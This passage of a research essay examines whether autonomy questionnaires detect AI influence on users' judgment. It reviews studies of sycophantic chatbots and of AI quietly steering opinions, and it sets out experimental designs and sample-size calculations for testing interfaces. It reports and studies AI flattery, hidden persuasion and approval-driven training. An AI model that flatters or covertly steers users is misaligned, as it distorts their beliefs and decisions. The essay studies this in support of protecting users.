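Buçinca and colleagues found better resistance to bad advice in 2021, but they did not ask about autonomy in that experiment. When they did ask, in the exercise study, people who had to decide before seeing the AI's choice gave some of the lowest autonomy scores, but they followed wrong advice as often as everyone else. One design could plausibly both improve resistance and lower felt autonomy, because having to work before getting help is annoying and can also make people think. Until someone shows both effects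 in one experiment, this is the weakest step in the argument. It matters least for a high score taken alone, and more when a team compares two versions and treats the one with the lower score as the greater threat to users' judgment.

### Preferring the adviser that agrees

People may also like an AI better because it weakens their judgment in a way that feels good. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the person. Participants read a reply that agreed with either the forum or GPT-4o. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict of their own.

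In all three, people who got the flattering replies were surer that they had been in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats, and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats those who received them said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. According to the paper's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective and fair about as often as the critical one.

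The study compared the flattering chatbot with one that, according to the preprint, was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and people may have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because the other was harsh. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear which group in the live chats showed worse judgment, because the conflicts were ambiguous and nobody had ruled on them. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because the flattering reply contradicted the forum's verdict.

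Users outside the laboratory also rate troubling conversations more favorably. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of them work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment, such as those in which a user lets the AI make her moral judgments.

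Claude models sorted the conversations by severity, from none to severe. The most common severe kind was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The models' ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

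In a separate set of conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those the researchers flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential got thumbs up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment. It is a correlation among people who chose to give feedback, so it doesn't show that the loss of judgment caused the approval. People with emotional problems may be both more likely to rely on the AI and more grateful for a reply. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may sometimes want to defer.

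Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm in the conversations, such as a user regretting a message the AI had drafted and writing phrases like "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted belief in 0.048%, but none of distorted value judgment. Perhaps it never happened that week, but users whose values an AI had shifted without their noticing would have no regret to express, either in the conversation or when asked about their autonomy. Both methods would therefore miss the cases in which the influence worked best. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound.

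### What happens when a team tunes a product to the score

A score that responds to only part of the influence becomes more misleading once someone tries to raise it. Suppose that an assistant shifts opinions by an amount $M$, that users notice a share $n$ of the shift, and that each unit they notice lowers their autonomy score $S$ by a fixed amount $k$:

$S = S_0 - k\,n\,M$.

The team can raise $S$ by reducing the influence or by making it harder to notice. With $S_0 = 6.5$ and $k = 5$, four versions of an assistant might compare as follows.

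| Version | Shift in opinions ($d$) | Share noticed | Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Steers less | 0.2 | 50% | 6.0 |
| Steers as much, less visibly | 0.4 | 25% | 6.0 |
| Steers more, almost invisibly | 0.6 | 10% | 6.2 |

The score can't distinguish the second version from the third, and a team that keeps the highest scorer will release the one that influences people most. The team can do this without intending to, by testing many small changes, such as shorter suggestions or text that sounds more like the user, and keeping those that users say leave them freer. The formula is a simplification that ignores everything else that affects how free people feel. A team could also raise the score honestly, by removing features that pester people. But the score gives the team no reason to prefer this, and less steering may make the product worse in other ways,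 such as by slowing it down.

Some evidence suggests that training on users' approval does something similar. Developers often reward an assistant during training with scores from a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would rather have. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that its developers had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more potential for disempowerment. Cheng and colleagues argue that optimizing for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Neither group studied autonomy scores, but users who fill in an autonomy scale straight after a session are also giving an immediate reaction.

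Psychologists disagree about whether such consequences are part of validity. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* includes the social consequences of using a score, so a scale that encouraged hidden influence would be less valid for that use. Borsboom and colleagues hold that validity depends only on whether the attribute causes the score. The autonomy scale's validity is doubtful on both accounts. Messick also treated validation as testing the inferences people draw from scores, and the inference from "users felt free" to "users would have concluded the same" lacks support.

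### If people endorse the result, what have they lost?

Some philosophers would say that the resident has lost nothing. Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by, however she came to have it. Gerald Dworkin similarly tied autonomy to a person's capacity to reflect on her desires and to accept or change them. The resident thought about the arguments, agreed with them and stands by her vote. If autonomy means endorsement, a questionnaire about acting willingly comes close to measuring it, and it doesn't matter that she never saw the alternative in which she heard from the shopkeepers.

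This reply is strong against anyone who equates autonomy with causal independence, which Deci and Ryan never did. But the influence may also have shaped the endorsement. An assistant that presents only one side of a question also limits the material its user has for reflection. Dworkin saw the general problem and required that the reflection itself be free of manipulation and similar interference. In the early 1990s, John Christman went further and made the history of a desire or belief central. Roughly, on his account a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process, provided nothing impaired her ability to reflect.

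Christman's test doesn't require causal independence. The writer who saw a replay of the session and accepted having left a neutral position may well pass it. The resident might also pass if she learned that the assistant had picked its three arguments by chance, but she would probably object if she learned that the firm repaving the street had paid for them. Her autonomy score would be the same in both cases, because she filled in the questionnaire without knowing which was true. A high score therefore establishes neither causal independence nor autonomy on a historical account.

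The co-writers who learned of their assistant's bias kept their opinions, which is some evidence of endorsement. But Christman asks about the process that actually formed those opinions, and the co-writers learned only that the assistant favored one side.

Sharma and colleagues instead ask whether a judgment is true to the person's deeper values. In their example, someone decides whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might mislead her about what grows there, push her without her noticing to rank jobs above nature, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her views. They don't count a change of behavior or a decision to defer as disempowering in itself. This is a more attractive ideal than causal independence because it leaves room for learning from an AI, but it is harder to measure. A researcher would have to know what her values were before the conversation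 to tell whether the AI had overridden them.

A designer who prefers endorsement can consistently use the scales if she claims only that users felt free and, provided she also asked them, that they stood by what they wrote. She can't claim that the AI didn't influence their conclusions.

### One signal among several

Teams look at the autonomy score alongside trust, satisfaction, complaints and how much of the AI's text people accept. Together, these weak signals can provide strong evidence, but only if they fail for different reasons. Trust, satisfaction and perceived autonomy all depend on what the user noticed, so hidden influence can leave all three high. Acceptance rates measure behavior, but they miss the writers in the 2026 co-writing experiments who used none of the AI's words and still moved toward its side.

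A high score can still be some evidence that an assistant preserves judgment. Suppose that half of all assistants preserve judgment, and that 80% of those get a high autonomy score. If the other half steer people openly, perhaps only 20% of them score high, and a high score raises the chance that an assistant preserves judgment from 50% to 80%. If they mostly steer quietly and 70% of them score high, the chance rises only to 53%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how common quiet influence is among similar tools, which a designer can't learn from the score. If teams have been tuning their products to raise the score, she should expect the second situation.

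A very low score is still good evidence that people felt coerced or pestered, which is reason enough to change the tool. It may also point to a real loss of control, as in the drone experiment. It isn't proof of influence, since people can feel unfree without being influenced, like the employee with the intrusive tool.

A high autonomy score alone does not justify concluding that users would have reached the same judgments if the AI had argued differently or said nothing. Surveying more people doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how free they felt. This doesn't imply that a high score is a sign of hidden influence, that the influence is harmful, or that feeling free is unimportant. Nor does it rule out using other self-reports, such as answers to a direct question about influence. The claim could be false for a particular kind of tool if experiments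 showed that the score reliably falls as the measured shift in users' judgments grows, even when the AI's influence is hard to see.

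## How should a claim that an interface preserves judgment be tested?

Researchers can test the claim by randomly varying which side the AI takes and measuring how much this changes users' conclusions. If an interface lets people reach their own conclusions, those conclusions should be similar whichever side the AI argues. Jakesch and colleagues used this design to test whether a writing assistant influences people. To evaluate an interface, researchers have to run the experiment with both the new interface and the one it would replace.

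### The experiment, step by step

Suppose a company's writing assistant shows finished sentences as the user types (interface A). Its designers have built an alternative that first asks the user what she thinks and shows arguments only when she requests them (interface B). They want to claim that B preserves judgment, and could test this as follows:

1. Choose several questions that have no agreed answer and on which many people are undecided, such as whether a town should close its main street to cars. Write arguments for and against, and have other people rate them so that the two sides are about equally persuasive.
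2. Randomly assign each volunteer to one of four groups: interface A with an AI that argues for the position, A with an AI that argues against it, and the same two versions of B.
3. Have everyone write a short text on the question with the assistant.
4. Take the assistant away and ask for each person's own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100, among unrelated questions that hide the purpose of the study.
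5. Only then ask how free she felt and how much the AI influenced her answer.
6. Ask for the judgment again several weeks later, still without the AI.

Step 4 separates what people think from what they let the assistant write. An AI can also influence people after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified simulated medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked without it.

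The questions about autonomy and influence come at the end of the session because they reveal its purpose, and because someone who has just said that she felt free may want her opinion to look like her own. They still come before the follow-up, so they could affect the judgments made there. To check, the designers could omit these questions for a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' follow-up judgments.

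The designers also need to check that the AI kept to its assigned side equally well under both interfaces. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to check the transcripts of all 240 investment conversations and found that the AI had argued for its assigned ranking in every one.

### The gap under each interface

The main outcome is the gap between the average judgments of the for and against groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual answers:

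$$G = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{for}} - \bar{y}_{\text{against}}}{s}.$$

This is an effect size *d*, calculated separately for each interface. If the questions in B make everyone warier of change, they lower both averages equally and the gap between them stays the same.

The second outcome is how closely reported influence matches the measured gap. The two are easiest to compare if people report in the same units, by estimating how many points the AI raised or lowered their answer. If the for group reports an average increase of one point and the against group reports an average decrease of one point, the reported gap is two points. Subtracting the reported gap from the measured gap gives the influence that people didn't report.

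The numbers in this example are invented, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Average support when the AI argued for the closure | 54 | 51.5 |
| Average support when the AI argued against it | 46 | 48.5 |
| Measured gap | 8 points (0.40) | 3 points (0.15) |
| Reported gap | 2 points (0.10) | 2 points (0.10) |
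| Unreported influence | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The side the AI took had less than half as much effect under interface B as under interface A. A team that looked only at the autonomy scores would still keep A, and one that asked only about influence would see no difference, since people reported the same two points under both.

The designers still couldn't say that B removes the AI's influence, because with about 780 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for B's gap would run from 0.05 to 0.25. They should decide beforehand how small a gap would count as preserving judgment, and claim success only if the whole interval lies below that value. If they set the limit at 0.20, B would fail despite being clearly better than A.

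The analysis should include everyone assigned to B, even those who skipped its questions because they found them annoying. Otherwise it would show only how well B works for people patient enough to use it.

Existing studies mostly measure reported influence in units that don't allow this comparison. Wang and colleagues found a modest correlation (about 0.22 to 0.25) between how helpful shoppers ranked each source and how far it had moved their ratings. That suggests some insight, but people can rank their sources in roughly the right order and still underestimate the influence of all of them.

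### The closest real experiments

Xu, Dash and colleagues came close to this design in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of twelve search results about raw milk, fluoridated water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Most pages included an AI summary of about 100 words, placed at the top or in the middle, that presented only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the same results without a summary. GPT-4o wrote the summaries entirely from those results, so they added no information.

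Compared with the control group, summaries of benefits made people's attitudes more favorable (*d* = 0.25) and summaries of harms made them less favorable (*d* = 0.27). The researchers also report how much placement changed each effect. Those figures imply a gap between the benefit and harm groups of about 0.66 standard deviations with the summary at the top of the page and 0.39 with it in the middle. The difference of 0.27 is uncertain (95% interval about 0.07 to 0.47), but moving the summary down the page seems to have removed a good part of its influence on attitudes.

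This did not show up in people's ratings. Xu and colleagues detected no effect of placement on how useful people found the summary, how much they trusted it, or whether they would turn such summaries off. They also detected no effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. They did not ask about autonomy, and participants could only look at a page, not click on anything.

The other recent study that bears directly on an interface feature is about warnings. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political question with an AI that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments, the notice reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%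 (95% interval 37% to 60%), without detectably reducing their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable additional effect.

This preprint is hard to reconcile with the failed warnings in the co-writing and sycophancy experiments. The co-writing experiment may have been too small to detect a partial benefit. A chatbot that openly argues may also be easier to resist than one that finishes sentences or offers sympathy, because people know what the warning refers to. A warning could therefore protect users of one product but not another, which is a reason to test each interface with its own AI.

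The table sets these experiments beside three from earlier sections.

| Experiment | What varied in the interface or the AI's manner | Side the AI took | Opinion asked beforehand | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Summary at the top or in the middle | Benefits or harms | No | Trust, usefulness |
| Wang and colleagues | Summary before or after the reviews | Positive or negative | Yes, after the seller's description | Helpfulness |
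| Rahman and colleagues | Personal or general arguments | One of six rankings | Yes, in the same session | Influence, trust, quality |
| Orchinik and Rand | Warning or none | Against the person's first answer, or random if it was near the middle | Yes, in the same session | Trust in AI generally |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, second experiment | Warning, debriefing or neither | One side per topic | Yes, weeks earlier | Balance, influence |

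All five measured opinions only in the short term.

### How many people it takes

A common standard is to recruit enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. To detect a difference of *d* between two groups, each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. For *d* = 0.2, roughly the effect of the co-writing assistant on opinions in 2023, that is about 390. Xu and colleagues planned for 400.

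Showing that an interface reduces influence takes far more people because researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own error. This doubles the 15.7 in the formula to 31.4. The quantity to detect also gets smaller. If the AI shifts opinions by 0.2 with interface A and by half that with interface B, researchers have to detect a difference of 0.1.

| What the researchers want to detect | Difference | People per group | Groups | Total |
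|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI shifts opinions at all | 0.2 | 390 | 2 | 780 |
| B halves the shift, with a one-sided AI against controls | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 3,100 | 4 | 12,600 |
| B halves the gap, with AIs on opposite sides | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 780 | 4 | 3,100 |

Steering participants in opposite directions doubles the difference, and since the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, each group can be a quarter of the size. Researchers with a one-sided AI could use fewer participants by dropping the controls and comparing the two assisted groups directly, with about 1,600 people in each. But if B's questions alone made people more favorable to the closure, the researchers couldn't separate that effect from the AI's influence.

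By contrast, the autonomy scores in the invented example differ by 0.9 points. If their standard deviation is 1.2, then *d* is 0.75 and 28 people per interface are enough. At the $1.50 that Jakesch and colleagues paid each participant, testing the scores would cost $84, while testing the gap would cost about $4,700 before fees and follow-ups. A team that tries ten versions of a feature will find it hard to justify spending $4,700 on each one.

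Interviews require even fewer resources. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an editor that shows writers how similar their draft is to an AI suggestion they consulted. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they wrote, then asked them which parts of the editor made the AI's influence easier to notice. This is a sensible way to find out whether a feature is understandable and worth testing further, but it can't show what the same people would have concluded if the AI had suggested something else.

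A reasonable compromise is to use interviews and scales to discard versions that confuse or annoy people, and run the full experiment only on the version the company wants to describe as preserving judgment.

### Asking for opinions first

If researchers ask for opinions before the task, they need fewer people, because much of the variation in final answers comes from what people already thought. If the earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.7, it falls from 780 people per group to about 400.

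The drawback of asking for people's views first is that they may then feel committed to them, which is why Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask. This commitment probably weakens an AI's influence but doesn't remove it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had people rate their attitude and explain it in writing before the conversation, and still found that the AI persuaded them.

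Commitment causes a further problem when testing interfaces. Interface B works partly by asking the user what she thinks before the AI says anything. If researchers ask everyone the same question minutes earlier, users of interface A also get some of that protection, so B may look useless even if it works.

Asking weeks in advance, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, avoids most of this. Researchers can also ask only a randomly chosen half of the participants, a design the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949. If the gap is about the same in both halves, asking first did not distort the result. With a few hundred people per group, though, this check would detect only a large effect of asking.

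Having the AI argue against each person's first answer can also make its influence look larger than it is. Orchinik and Rand did this for everyone whose answer was not near the middle of the scale, and they point out that the resulting before-and-after change is not a clean estimate of persuasion. As with the students in the spanking study, people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time anyway, and this drift would be counted as the AI's influence.

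Orchinik and Rand's comparison between warned and unwarned people remains fair because both groups drift, but the drift can make the warning's percentage effect look smaller. Suppose unwarned people move 8 points and warned people move 4, and 2 points of each shift are drift. The warning has then reduced persuasion from 6 points to 2, by two thirds rather than half. The 48% reduction they report may therefore be an underestimate.

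Randomly assigning the AI's side keeps drift from affecting the gap, but some people will already agree with the AI. In the investment experiment, 35 of the 240 participants started with the exact ranking the AI later recommended, so they could not move closer to it.

### Topics, slant and politeness

A test on a single topic can't show whether an interface works in general or only for questions like that one. Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits influenced people more when they knew little about the issue, so a test limited to familiar controversies could make an assistant look safer than it is. Orchinik and Rand used housing policy in one experiment and fifteen political questions in the other. The amount of persuasion varied a lot between topics, but they found no sign that the percentage of it removed by the warning varied too. This suggests the warning's effect may generalize,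 although with so few people per topic they could easily have missed real differences.

The AI's slant also needs to be strong enough for its effect to be measured. Most real assistants are less one-sided than those in the co-writing experiments, and a slant half as strong would roughly halve the gap and quadruple the number of people needed. A strong slant is therefore more practical for comparing interfaces, as long as nobody presents the resulting gap as the influence of the real product. However, an interface might help people notice blatant bias but not mild bias. Researchers could check for this by adding a smaller set of groups that use the assistant as the company ships it.

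Having the AI argue for a position with one group and against it with another doesn't cancel demand effects. People who go along with the AI out of politeness move up in the for group and down in the against group, which widens the gap. Politeness would mislead the comparison of interfaces only if one interface encouraged it more, and an assistant that keeps asking for the user's own view might well discourage it. Rahman and colleagues told participants that keeping their ranking was as acceptable as changing it. Orchinik and Rand went further in their housing experiment by adding an incentivized choice of which of two organizations with different views on development should receive a donation. Agreeing just to be polite is harder there because the choice affects where money goes.

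### Judgments weeks later

The follow-up shows whether the interface made a lasting difference or only changed what people said at the end of a session. People are also less likely to answer out of politeness, particularly if the second survey seems unrelated to the first. But influence fades, which makes a difference between A and B harder to detect. If the effect on opinions about the main street faded as it did in the political conversations, where about 40% remained after a month, A's gap of 0.40 would fall to 0.16. The researchers would then need about 4,900 people in each group to detect that B had halved the gap.

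Showing that some of A's gap had survived takes about 610 people per group, so a study that started with 780 per group could still do it if nearly four in five came back. It couldn't show much about B.

Dropout can bias the results. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of unwarned participants dropped out after random assignment, compared with 11.6% of those who read the more specific warning, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.064). If an annoying interface drives away the people whom the AI would have influenced most, the gap measured among those who remain will understate the true gap. Researchers should therefore try to survey everyone again, including those who abandoned the writing task, and wait until after the follow-up to explain that the AI was biased.

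### What a small gap cannot show

An interface could also produce a small gap by getting people to ignore the AI, or by hiding its arguments where nobody reads them. To tell careful users from dismissive ones, researchers have to vary the strength of the arguments as well as their direction. A strong argument for closing the main street might cite injuries to pedestrians before and after a trial closure, and a weak one might mention that a famous actor likes car-free streets. The arguments against the closure would vary in the same way, and raters from both camps would judge the quality of all the arguments beforehand.

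Interface B's average gap of 0.15 could then come about in two quite different ways (these figures are invented too).

| | Gap with strong arguments | Gap with weak arguments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Interface B, if users weigh the arguments better | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Interface B, if users pay less attention to the AI | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Only the first version of B protects people's judgment in the sense Mill would have cared about. Telling the two versions apart requires about 550 people in each of B's four groups.

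Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec did something similar with writing advice in *Think Before You Accept* (2026). Students in a data science course drafted a research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them flawed on purpose. One of these recommended a theory and cited invented references. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to justify each decision in writing. The analysis included 129 students.

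| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Accept or reject, with a written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

If all the suggestions had been flawed, the researchers could not have told whether the students had become more discerning or just more reluctant to accept any suggestion. The result is promising, but students who wrote reasons still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and Tao and colleagues found many of the reasons superficial. The flawed suggestions also had clear errors, which are rare in arguments about a town's main street.

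A warning may be more likely to produce the reluctant kind of user. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had come to see ChatGPT as politically biased were less persuaded when it tried to correct their misconceptions. A test that measured only the size of the shift would count this as better protection. Orchinik and Rand's AI argued about political questions with reasonable points on both sides, so their experiment can't show whether warned people also resisted good arguments. They name this as a question for future research.

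The gap also doesn't measure any influence the two AIs share. If both discuss the main street only in terms of traffic, or both make people more neutral, the for and against groups may hold similar views that they wouldn't have reached alone. A fifth group that writes without an AI would reveal this if its opinions had a different average or a wider spread.

In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose another way to separate welcome from unwelcome influence. They compare an AI's effect with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then give their opinions again. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six ordinary language models. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel, so that any effect of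 chatting with an AI would show up in both groups.

Across 65 policy proposals, the policy conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations did not. A designer could use this as a second check on interface B. B should shrink the gap when the AI argues for an assigned side, but still let people move as a well-informed group would when the AI only informs them.

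Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to match the polls, because an AI could produce the same shifts in a very different way. Their own data hint at this, since opinions moved closer together in the polls but slightly further apart after the AI conversations. The movement apart was not detectably greater than in the group that talked about travel (*p* = 0.07).
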